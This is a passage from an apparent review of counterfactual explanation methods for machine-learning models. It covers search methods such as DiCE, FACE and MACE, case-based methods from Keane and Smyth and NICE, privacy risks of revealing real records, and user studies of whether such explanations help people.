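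Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks using four datasets about income, credit and bail, with 500 test instances each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten per instance. When asked for ten on the bail data, the next best method mostly returned duplicates or failures. As expected, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the query instance than those of methods without the diversity term.

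The constraints rule out infeasible changes only where someone has specified them. Without them, DiCE generated a counterfactual in which a person reached a higher income partly by getting married, presumably because married people in the data earn more. In another, a defendant would have got bail if he had been Caucasian. An engineer checking a model for bias would want to see the second result, but the defendant can't act on it. Mothilal and colleagues suggest filtering the results afterwards with known causal rules, such as that nobody gains a degree while getting younger.

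### A path through dense data

Poyiadzi and colleagues object to the "closest possible world" as a goal because a small change in a model's inputs may be hard or impossible for the person to make. An unsuccessful life insurance applicant with a severe disability might be told to do more sport, and a low-skilled mortgage applicant might be told to double their salary. Their method, FACE, looks for a counterfactual that the person could reach by a series of short moves through regions of the data where real people are found.

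One search method builds a network out of the dataset. Each instance is a node, and the program links two instances if they lie within a chosen distance of each other. It leaves out links that no one could follow, such as those that require a change of sex or a drop in age, and a user can exclude others, such as those that require a divorce. The weight of a link is its length multiplied by a penalty for low data density at its midpoint. In the method's experiments the penalty is −log(density), so a link where the density is 0.01 has over six times the weight of an equally long link where it is 0.5. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to an instance that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense region.

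The counterfactual that Poyiadzi and colleagues' method selects can be further from the query instance than the nearest one. In their main illustration, two of four candidates lie in nearly empty regions. A third lies among plenty of real cases, but a gap in the data separates it from the query instance. They prefer the fourth, which is further away than the third but connected to the query instance by an unbroken band of data.

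The counterfactual found depends on how long a single link in the path may be. On an artificial dataset, a limit of 0.25 gave no counterfactual, 0.5 gave a good one, and 2 gave a bad one. The cost formula uses the density only at a link's midpoint, so a long link can cross a region with no data. A deeper problem is that the path runs through different people, each recorded once, so a chain of applicants with incomes from £20,000 to £40,000 does not show that anyone has moved along it. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave comparing these paths with real changes over time to future work.

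### Guaranteeing the nearest answer

Gradient search gives no proof that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest one. This matters because a counterfactual that is near but not nearest can mislead. Freiesleben describes one in which an applicant's gender has changed along with some other feature. If the change of gender had no effect on the decision, the explanation would wrongly suggest that gender was a cause.

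*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduces MACE, a method that gives a guarantee by translating the model into logic. Each route through a decision tree becomes a clause such as "income is over 35, debt is under 10, and the outcome is approval". Each unit of a neural network becomes an equation with separate cases. Another formula requires the candidate to lie within distance δ of the query instance. A satisfiability solver, a program used to check code for errors, then either finds an instance that satisfies all the formulas or proves that none exists.

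MACE then finds the smallest distance by binary search. With distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, it first tries δ = 0.5. If the solver finds a counterfactual within that distance, MACE tries 0.25 next, and if the solver proves that there is none, MACE tries 0.75. Each try halves the remaining range, so ten tries locate the smallest distance to within 0.001 and seventeen to within 0.00001. MACE returns a counterfactual and a proven lower bound, which is a distance within which no counterfactual exists. The counterfactual is therefore the nearest one up to a tolerance that the user sets.

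Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets and four types of model, with 500 refused or otherwise negative cases each time. MACE always found a counterfactual whose values were of the permitted types and within the permitted ranges. Compared with the other methods, it reduced the average distance by 70% on census data about income, 75% on credit data and 21% on bail data. One of those methods returned the nearest existing row with a different prediction. MACE improved on that by at most 8% on the bail data but by 47% to 93% on the census data.

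Even when the search is exact, which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance measure the user chose. For a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on the census data, 20% of the nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age under Manhattan distance, but 84% did when distance meant the largest single change. When Karimi and colleagues ruled out changes to age, the replacements for the counterfactuals that had changed it were on average twice as far away under Manhattan distance.

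To give this guarantee, a solver needs the whole model written out, whereas some other methods need only its outputs. The search can also take a lot of computing time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it as straightforward for linear models but computationally hard for deep networks and large tree ensembles. The neural networks that Karimi and colleagues explained had only two layers of ten units.

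Search has improved for tree ensembles, which are among the most widely used models for tabular data. Each tree splits the data at thresholds, so an ensemble divides feature space into boxes, each with a constant prediction. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the closest box with a different outcome. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) indexes the boxes in advance, so each query is a lookup instead of a new optimisation problem, and it finds provably nearest answers fast enough for interactive use. Where users still need a solver, the best type depends on the ensemble. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares four types of solver on ten datasets. According to the survey in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, constraint programming is the most versatile, while MaxSAT, which satisfies as many weighted logical conditions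 as possible, does best when each tree casts a single vote.

### The same search produces adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but is misclassified by a model, usually because an attacker has altered it slightly. Freiesleben cites a replica turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle. The attacker looks for a small change that moves the input across the decision boundary, which is the same objective given at the start of this section. Wachter and colleagues call one definition of such an attack "a counterfactual by a different name".

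In simple cases, counterfactual searches and adversarial attacks find the same point. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, moves an input in the direction that changes the score fastest, just far enough to reach the boundary. In the loan example, it adds £1,000 to the income and takes £2,000 off the debt, which is the unscaled Euclidean answer in the table. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the search of Wachter and colleagues returns the same point as DeepFool and another standard attack when the model is linear near the query instance and the settings are suitable. They also compared the methods on census and bail data, ranking the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation between explanation and attack was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both came from the same family of methods.

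In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in meaning. A person can follow the reason "Your income would have had to be £35,000", but not a list of altered pixels. Freiesleben replies that attacks on tables of meaningful features also exist, as do understandable counterfactuals for images, and instead distinguishes the two by the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. A classifier that was never wrong would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 nearest to a given handwritten 3, but no adversarial examples.

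Freiesleben's argument shows that the concepts differ, but it is less useful for sorting actual outputs because the test needs a true label, which hypothetical cases often lack. Nobody can observe whether this applicant would have repaid the loan on £35,000, though a person can label a picture of a digit by looking at it.

### Points unlike any real case

Images also show most clearly why a search for the nearest point tends to find a strange input. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and nearly all combinations of their values show nothing recognisable. The training images fill a tiny part of the space, and images of different digits lie far apart. The model has to switch from one class to another somewhere between them, where there is no training data. The nearest point across the boundary is therefore likely to fall in that region, where the model's output is unreliable.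 Freiesleben argues that the problem is smaller for tables because they have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and because distances that favour few changes preserve more of those dependencies. A search on a table can still return impossible values, as with the house with 2.312 rooms.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. In most of the accounts Freiesleben reviews, the cause is the shape of the model in or near regions without data. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) instead trace adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that predict the outcome well but that people don't notice. If that is right, a strange counterfactual may accurately show what the model relies on, though it still wouldn't help an applicant.

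A common remedy is to search only among instances that a generative network trained to imitate the data can produce. This makes the results more realistic, but it doesn't separate explanations from attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared one such explanation method with an attack that works the same way, and proved that the two have the same objective if they share a generator and every feature can change.

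More realistic counterfactuals also often do worse on other measures. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Its own method, DANCE, gave the most plausible counterfactuals, but greater plausibility often meant less diversity, especially where strong relationships between features leave few ways to change them. *PAR* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between plausibility and proximity. It also finds that methods which run a new optimisation for each person are sometimes slightly better on validity or proximity, but are much slower than its own pre-trained generator.

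Crossing the decision boundary is no longer the hard part, since most of the methods for single cases in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues achieved perfect validity. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 methods and checks the reimplementations against the originally reported results, which earlier benchmarks had not done systematically. It sorts the methods into six families, each with its own weakness. Gradient search is fast but may return a case that no real person could match, exact solvers can slow down exponentially as models grow, and methods with a generative network depend on how well that network has learned the data. Methods that start from existing instances avoid invented cases most directly, but they are limited to what the dataset contains.

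## Building a counterfactual from existing instances

The simplest way to avoid an invented case is to return the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest case in the dataset to which the model gives the other outcome. This makes it a valid counterfactual by definition, but it often differs from the query instance in many features at once, so a refused applicant can't tell which differences mattered. Measuring the applicant's distance to every approved one can also be slow on a large dataset. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, notes that using only a sample is faster but may return a more distant case.

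In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth illustrate the problem with an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The table gives one query instance and two existing instances on the other side of the decision boundary.

| Feature | Query instance | One difference | Four differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
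| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Meal | Empty stomach | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction | Over | Under | Under |

The "one difference" column shows the drinker that another half-hour would have been enough to be under the limit. The person in the last column is also under the limit, but the extra time, the meal or the difference in sex could each explain why. Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it changes at most two features, a cut-off they base on psychological research into how people learn categories.

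### How rare good pairs are

A native counterfactual pair consists of two existing instances that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features. To find out how common such pairs are, Keane and Smyth counted the features that differed between instances of different classes in 20 standard datasets. Native counterfactual pairs made up 1.5% of the pairs compared in the blood-alcohol data and 0.3% in both the iris and congressional votes data. In the other 17 datasets, the share rounded to zero. In 15 of the 20 datasets, at least 99% of the pairs differed in more than four features.

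The count used exact matching, so two applicants who earn £30,000 and £30,001 differ on income, although nobody would mention the difference in an explanation. Keane and Smyth therefore allow a matching tolerance, which treats two values as equal if they are, for instance, within 1% of each other. With a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of the instances in Abalone, a shellfish dataset, have a good counterfactual. In a liver disease dataset, only 4% have one with a tolerance of 0.025.

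The share of pairs also understates how many instances have a good counterfactual, because each instance needs only one suitable partner. Abalone has 4,177 instances and 15.6 million opposite-class pairs. About 420 good pairs could cover a fifth of the instances if no instance appeared twice, yet they would round to 0% of all pairs. Even so, a method that could only look up existing pairs would leave nearly four in five Abalone instances without a good explanation.

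### Reusing a pair as a template

Keane and Smyth's solution comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. A native counterfactual pair records a small change that was enough to switch the class for one instance, and the same kind of change may work for a similar instance that has no good partner of its own. The features on which the pair agrees are its match-features, and those on which it differs are its difference-features. The method has four steps:

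1. Find the native counterfactual pair with a member most similar to the query instance and in the same class. Either member of a pair can play this part, so each pair enters the library twice.
2. Build a new instance. Copy the values of the match-features from the query instance and the values of the difference-features from the pair's other member.
3. Ask the model for the new instance's class. If it differs from the query's class, the new instance is a good counterfactual.
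4. If it doesn't, keep the match-features as they are and try other values for the difference-features. Take these values from existing instances in the class of the pair's other member, beginning with those nearest to the query, until the class changes or the instances run out.

The two drinkers in the table who differ only in duration can serve as the pair for a second, invented drinker. He is a man of 82 kg who has had 6.5 units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the model puts him over the limit. Weight, gender, meal and units are match-features, so the new instance keeps his values for all four. Duration is the only difference-feature, so its value, 1.5 hours, comes from the pair. If the model still predicts "over" for this instance, the program turns to the nearest existing drinkers who are under the limit. Suppose the first of them has a duration of two hours, and the model predicts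 "under" when the program combines that duration with the man's other values. The explanation is then that he would have been under the limit if the duration had been two hours.

The neighbour in the fourth step might be a woman who had eaten a full meal, but the program takes only her duration, so the answer never changes more than two features. It may still be further away than necessary. If 1.75 hours would have been enough for the invented drinker but none of the neighbours has that value, the method won't find it. A gradient search isn't limited to values that appear in the neighbours.

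Allowing approximate matches also weakens the reasoning behind the template. Keane and Smyth describe the difference-features as solely responsible for the pair's change of class, which is true when the other features match exactly. When they match only approximately, several small differences might also have helped push the second instance across the boundary. Those differences don't carry over to the new instance, so it may not change class. The model check in the third step catches these failures, so they reduce the number of cases the method can explain but don't produce false explanations.

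### How many cases it can explain

Keane and Smyth tested the method on five datasets. They repeatedly set aside 10% of the instances as queries and built the library of pairs from the rest. With a tolerance of 1–2%, only about 11% of instances had a good counterfactual in the data. Copying from the nearest pair raised the average share to just over 40%, and trying values from further neighbours raised it to just under 94%. For a wine dataset with 6,400 instances, 12 features and seven classes, the share rose from 6% to almost 90%, using a library of 559 cases.

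The new counterfactuals were not much further from their queries than the natural ones. Keane and Smyth divided the distance between each query and its new counterfactual by the average distance within the natural pairs. This ratio averaged about 1.2 after simple copying and about 1.1 after adaptation; the highest ratio after copying was about 1.55, on the liver data. When both steps produced an answer and the program kept the closer one, the ratio fell below 1 on all five datasets, so it makes sense to run the fourth step even when the third succeeds.

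These ratios use the natural pairs as the standard, and Keane and Smyth did not compare the distances with those of counterfactuals a search would find. They also treat a short distance as a proxy for a useful explanation, and say that testing usefulness itself would require user trials.

### More pairs and a stricter check

The 2020 method relies on a single pair, which may be a poor guide. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) extends it to the k nearest pairs, each of which may suggest different features to change. The program builds candidates from all of them, discards those that fail the model check and sorts the rest by similarity to the query.

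The new version also requires the model to put the candidate in the same class as the instance that supplied its new values, whereas the earlier version accepted any change of class. The two checks are equivalent when there are only two classes, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose a bank's model can approve an application, refuse it or send it to a human reviewer, and the program builds a candidate for a refused applicant using values from the approved member of a pair. If the model sends the candidate to a reviewer, the candidate passes the old check but fails the new one.

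In tests on ten datasets with a model that combines many small decision trees, a large enough k gave good counterfactuals for more than 80% of the queries in every dataset. On average, this coverage was almost double that of the one-pair version with adaptation. The closest counterfactuals were about three times closer than those obtained by simple copying from one pair. Reaching the shortest distances usually took a larger k than reaching the best coverage, so continuing the search after finding a first counterfactual can produce a closer one. The range of features that the explanations changed tripled, but it still varied widely between datasets. Together, the counterfactuals for a credit dataset changed only a quarter of the available features, while those for Abalone changed over 80%.

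The near-doubling implies that the one-pair version explained around half of the queries in this test, far fewer than the 94% of the year before. Some of the gap probably comes from the stricter check and the smaller library, which Smyth and Keane limited to twice the number of test queries. The 94% is therefore better read as a result for five datasets under a lenient rule than as a general success rate.

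### NICE: mixing the query with its neighbour

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) always returns a counterfactual, which matters to users such as a bank that has to explain every refusal. It first finds the query's nearest unlike neighbour, the closest existing instance from another class, considering only instances that the model classifies correctly. It then copies the neighbour's values into the query one feature at a time. In each round, it tries every remaining difference separately, keeps the one with the highest reward and stops as soon as the class changes. In the worst case, it copies every difference and arrives at the neighbour, which the model already places in the other class.

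The reward depends on which property the user wants. For sparsity, it is how far the model's score moves towards the other class, so the program copies the most effective feature first. For proximity, it is that movement divided by the added distance. For plausibility, it is the movement multiplied by the drop in the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs unusual instances poorly.

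Brughmans and colleagues give an example from census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The query instance is a divorced saleswoman whom the model predicts to be below that threshold. Her nearest unlike neighbour differs from her in three features.

| Feature | Query instance | Nearest unlike neighbour | NICE for sparsity or proximity | NICE for plausibility |
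|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | $0 | $5,178 | $5,178 | $5,178 |
| Age | 52 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Weekly hours | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The capital gain alone is enough to change the prediction. The plausibility version must have copied the age first, since it would have stopped after copying the capital gain. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that people with larger capital gains in these data also tend to be older, so the extra two years bring the instance closer to real cases. But the change in age also makes the explanation less useful to the woman, who might conclude that she has to wait.

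NICE always finds a counterfactual but sets no limit on the number of features it changes, whereas the Keane–Smyth method changes at most two but may find no counterfactual. To compare them, Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version of the Keane–Smyth method and ran it on 40 datasets. It found counterfactuals for 63% of the test cases with neural networks and 48% with random forests. One of these datasets has 168 features, and two instances in different classes will rarely agree on at least 166 of them, so the method may have had few pairs to work with there.

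### Real values in impossible combinations

Keane and Smyth argue that reusing feature values from real cases should make counterfactuals more plausible. The 2021 paper builds on this idea by distinguishing endogenous counterfactuals, which use only values that occur in existing instances, from exogenous ones, which may contain values that no instance has, such as a fractional number of rooms. Copying rules out such values, but the copied values may not make sense together.

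An endogenous counterfactual can still be implausible, like the earlier example of a 19-year-old with twenty years of employment. The age could come from the query instance and the twenty years from a 50-year-old whom the bank approved. Both values come from real instances, and the model will classify the combination like any other row. A program can also produce an implausible combination when it starts from a whole neighbour and then restores the features that the applicant can't change. Guidotti warns that the result then needs to be checked with the model again and may no longer count as endogenous.

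Using a native counterfactual pair as a template gives some protection against implausible combinations of values, because the new values occurred together in a real row whose other features resemble the query's. The protection is stronger when the query is closer to the pair. The adaptation step weakens it, because the neighbour that supplies the new values may differ from the query in several other features.

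Smyth and Keane did not measure how far their counterfactuals fell outside the data, because they considered such measures irrelevant to an endogenous method, which copies its values from real instances. This assumes that combining real values gives a plausible instance, which is what those measures would test. Brughmans and colleagues, whose method also copies real values, expect that a mixture of two real rows will most likely have a higher autoencoder error than either row. Their results fit this expectation, as the unaltered neighbour did better on nearly every measure of plausibility they tried than the versions of NICE that mix it with the query. It was also more robust to a change of model. When they gave counterfactuals built for a neural network to a random forest trained on the same data, 94% of the unaltered neighbours still had the other outcome, compared with 68% of the sparsest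 hybrids.

A more direct test for impossible combinations is to check counterfactuals against rules about which values can occur together. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) applies such rules to the output of DiCE, a search method that returns several varied counterfactuals. On two of the paper's four datasets, every DiCE counterfactual broke at least one rule, as did 97.1% and 55.9% on the other two. The paper's own method produced counterfactuals that broke none, but they were slightly less diverse and the method took about three to ten times as long to run as DiCE. DiCE doesn't copy whole values from a neighbour, so these figures aren't evidence about the Keane–Smyth method. But the same check would work on that method's output, and would be better evidence that the combinations are possible than where the values came from.

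### Comparisons with search

NICE had much better coverage and speed than the search methods that Brughmans and colleagues tested. It found a valid counterfactual for every case, while DiCE found one for 70% of the cases with neural networks and 63% with random forests. For a neural network, the sparsity version of NICE took about 15 milliseconds per explanation and DiCE took over two minutes. For a random forest, the times were about 0.6 seconds and 34 minutes. The comparison puts DiCE at a disadvantage, because Brughmans and colleagues gave all the methods the same access to the model, so DiCE couldn't use the gradients that speed up its search on neural networks.

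Their ranking of the Keane–Smyth method is less informative because it combines the quality of the method's counterfactuals with the number of cases where it found none. A method received the worst rank for every case it failed to explain. The Keane–Smyth method came near the bottom of ten methods on plausibility, with an average rank of about 6.7 for both kinds of model, whereas the unaltered neighbour averaged about 3. The failed cases also explain how it could rank behind DiCE on sparsity even though it never changes more than two features.

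Furman and colleagues reach a different conclusion about plausibility in their 2026 benchmark. They found that a case-based method, which they attribute to Keane and Smyth, stayed closest to the real data of all the methods for single cases, but its counterfactuals were significantly further from the query than those of the search methods. The two studies used different measures and implementations, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Both find that keeping counterfactuals close to real cases puts them further from the query. Guidotti's survey similarly finds that explainers that select existing instances or real feature values typically offer the best trade-offs but aren't outstanding on any one property.

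The extra distance between the query and the counterfactual depends on how a method uses the neighbour. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, ran four methods on the same data and recorded the average distance from query to counterfactual.

| Dataset | Existing instance | NICE | DiCE with gradients | Search of Wachter and colleagues |
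|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
| ACS Income | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| HELOC (home credit) | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.07 |

NICE found closer counterfactuals than DiCE on all four datasets, although DiCE also optimizes for diversity. Wachter and colleagues' search found the closest ones on three of the four, but it failed on about 8% of the HELOC cases. It also treats every feature as a number, so a counterfactual may have an occupation value that falls between two occupations. Its average distance of 0.01 on COMPAS suggests changes too small to mean much to the person concerned.

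An ordinary search can produce counterfactuals that are far from sparse. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a search in the style of Wachter and colleagues changed about 62 features on average, which would be useless as an explanation for a patient or a doctor. This is partly because the search penalised the squared distance, which favours many small changes, whereas Wachter and colleagues chose the summed distance to avoid them. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a search over the 20 most important features. The same study reduces FACE to returning the nearest training instance of the desired class, without the path through dense data that distinguishes the method. Researchers may therefore list a method in a results table without having tested it as published.

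### Access to the data, and what it reveals

Methods that copy from existing instances need the data rows themselves, while a search needs only a model it can query and perhaps a few summary figures, such as the spread of each feature. Keane and Smyth assume access to the training data but acknowledge some debate about whether it would always be available. A bank explaining its own decisions has this data, but an outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the decisions would not. The auditor could still collect other rows and use the model to classify them.

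If the bank returns the nearest unlike neighbour in full, a refused applicant receives a real customer's financial record. An applicant who recognises a colleague from the age, occupation and postcode also learns the colleague's income and debts. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack and associate it with methods that find counterfactuals among existing instances. The Keane–Smyth method reveals less in any one answer, because at most two values come from someone else and the applicant already knows the rest. NICE reveals an amount between these two, depending on how many values it copies.

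Even a mixed row may match a real one. Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual. NICE averaged 0.76 matches on Adult, about 3 on COMPAS and almost zero on HELOC, which has 23 features. The two search methods averaged zero or very close to it on every dataset. More matches don't always mean more exposure, because a profile shared by three people doesn't single out any of them, whereas one exact match may identify someone.

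Babaei and colleagues also tested membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Their attacker had a collection of counterfactuals and some reference records but no access to the model. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that the attack scores a random member of the training set higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. On the three larger datasets, the attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 for every counterfactual method. On COMPAS, the smallest dataset, it was 0.62 against NICE and 0.69 against the search of Wachter and colleagues.

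Babaei and colleagues conclude that methods based on existing instances are more vulnerable. But on COMPAS, the attack did best against a search method whose output never matched a training record, so avoiding real records doesn't keep membership secret. Averages over everyone can also hide serious exposure for a few people. If the attacker may wrongly label only 1% of non-members as members, guessing identifies 1% of members, while the attack on the method that returns existing rows identified 4.7% on HELOC and 3.1% on Adult.

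Goethals and colleagues propose k-anonymous counterfactuals as a defence. In a k-anonymous release, each published profile fits at least k people, usually because the publisher has replaced exact values with broader ones, such as an income of £40,000 to £50,000. But the model may approve some people in the broader group and refuse others. In tests with k = 2, the lowest useful setting, *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that the technique usually protected sensitive attributes better but made the explanations much less valid.

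The person who asks for an explanation may want privacy too, for instance to find out what would have to change without first telling the bank anything. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir et al., 2025) describes protocols that let a user retrieve the exact nearest accepted instance from an institution's database while the institution learns nothing about the user's features. The user can also fix some features in advance and keep that choice secret. The protocols protect the database to varying degrees, but the answer is still an accepted person's record, so the risk of linkage remains for the people in the database.

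## Whether counterfactuals help the people who receive them

Researchers can calculate a counterfactual's distance, sparsity and plausibility without testing whether it helps anyone. In 2021 Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found that 36 included a user study of some kind and 25 tested a specific method on people. Only seven of the 100 papers that proposed a method compared it with another method in a user study. Many of the user studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics, and the share of papers with a user study was falling as the literature grew. By 2025 there were more than 350 methods, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025).

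Reviewers disagree about what some early studies found. According to Keane and colleagues, what-if, why-not, how-to and why explanations all improved people's performance in a 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports that the what-if group in the same experiment did no better than people who got no explanation.

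Someone may like an explanation without getting better at predicting the model's output, and may learn to predict the output without understanding the model's subject, such as diabetes or lending. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes a study by van der Waa and colleagues of an app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Participants who received rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative felt they understood it better than those who received no explanation. But they were no better at predicting the advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

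### Predicting the model's decisions

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving, using the same five features as Keane and Smyth's example. Each participant first judged 40 drinkers, and after each answer saw the app's decision with one of three kinds of text. They then judged 40 more drinkers without feedback. The table gives the average accuracy over both rounds and the average total scores on two questionnaires.

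| Text shown with the decision | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: on 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal: he is over because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation: he is over | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation, but the difference was fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Half the drinkers were over the limit, so anyone who always guessed "over" would have scored 50%. The causal group did not differ reliably from either of the others. This is evidence that counterfactual explanations improve accuracy slightly compared with no explanation, but not that they work better than causal explanations.

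The order was different in the questionnaires. People given counterfactuals were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted the app more than people given causal explanations, but they did not score reliably higher on either scale than people given no explanation.

The kind of feature made more difference than the kind of explanation. Between the first round and the second, participants improved on questions about gender and stomach fullness but not on questions about units, weight or time, whichever text they had seen. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, since drinking time had 60 possible values in their materials and gender had two. They suggest that people may find it easier to understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. No counterfactual method at the time prioritized categorical features. However,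 an applicant told only to reach "good" still needs to know what score that requires.

Counterfactuals also seem to take more mental effort. Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at one picture after hearing a causal statement but at several after hearing a counterfactual. They also review experiments in which people were slower and less accurate when working out how a changed input would affect a model than when predicting its output.

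### Learning about the world, and acting on it

The drink-driving app applies a standard formula for blood alcohol, so anyone who learns to predict the app also learns something about alcohol. Many other models rely on correlations, so a person who understands such a model can still draw the wrong conclusion about the world.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group judged nine features, including education, expensive haircuts and owning an office plant, without hearing about any AI system. A second group also learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received the same information plus a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted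 at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it. Those who saw counterfactuals did not have higher expectations than those who saw only the prediction, but they did give stronger recommendations. For example, they were more willing to recommend an office plant, even though they did not think plants were a better sign of a high salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed participants' beliefs about causes.

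The effect was fairly small but appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. Half of them also read that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated factor need not cause a higher salary. Among those who read this, recommendations in the counterfactual group fell to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction.

This mistake does more harm with some models than with others. Buying a plant might change the system's prediction about Tom, but it won't change his pay. A bank's model, however, decides who gets a loan, so if some feature improves the model's assessment of an applicant, a refused borrower who acquires it may get the loan even if the feature has no effect on repayment.

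Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people reapply successfully. Their participants played the role of career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship, and chose courses for each student to take before applying again. The refusal letter contained either a counterfactual or "reason codes", a list of the features that had most affected the decision. Neither the decision algorithm nor the explanation accounted for the timetable, which determined how soon a student could finish each course.

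Letters with counterfactuals and letters with reason codes led to similar rates of success. When the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual's suggestion, participants given counterfactuals chose slower plans than those given reason codes. Most people with counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while people with reason codes more often weighed acceptance against speed. In a later experiment, participants shown two counterfactuals instead of one succeeded more often than those given reason codes, but their plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the suggestions. The experimenters built that conflict into the task, so the result shows that a counterfactual can mislead in this way but not how often it does. Real applicants also have circumstances that the bank's data omit, such as childcare that rules out extra shifts.

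Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though reason codes served them at least as well as one counterfactual. This is a problem for research that relies on ratings. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses 30 scenarios to model people's overall satisfaction from their ratings of other qualities. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals for understandability, plausibility, satisfaction and perceived accuracy. Researchers can use such ratings to learn which properties people like, but they need a task with right and wrong answers to test whether people understood.

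### How many changes are too many?

Keane and Smyth's limit of two changed features does not come from tests of explanations. In their 2021 review, Keane and colleagues describe the preference for sparse explanations as a matter of intuition, "sometimes with a hand-wave to psychological research". Few papers give a specific number, and the numbers given range from one or two features to between eight and 30. The user studies that had found counterfactuals useful in general all changed one feature at a time, so they couldn't show whether changing two or five would have been worse.

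Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm made the first direct tests in 2020. According to Keane and colleagues, participants rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than explanations with one. Warren and colleagues mention an experiment in which people seemed to prefer three or four. These findings are again about preferences, and people may prefer a fuller explanation without being able to use it better. Tešić and Hahn suggest that explanations with several features might mislead people less about causes, because simpler explanations influence causal beliefs more. However, they expect longer explanations to take more time and satisfy people less.

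The evidence therefore supports changing few features, but it doesn't show that two is the best number, and it counts against always preferring a single change. Keane and colleagues' proposal for standard benchmarks roughly defines a good counterfactual as one with three or fewer changes. A slightly looser limit would not make natural examples common, because nearly all opposite-class pairs in most of Keane and Smyth's datasets differed in more than four features.

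### The smallest change or a typical case?

A counterfactual just across the decision boundary may be a poor example of its new class. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) investigated whether people would produce such borderline cases themselves. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 that it had labelled a 3. The students used a drawing tool to add or erase pixels so that the program would label the digit correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes.

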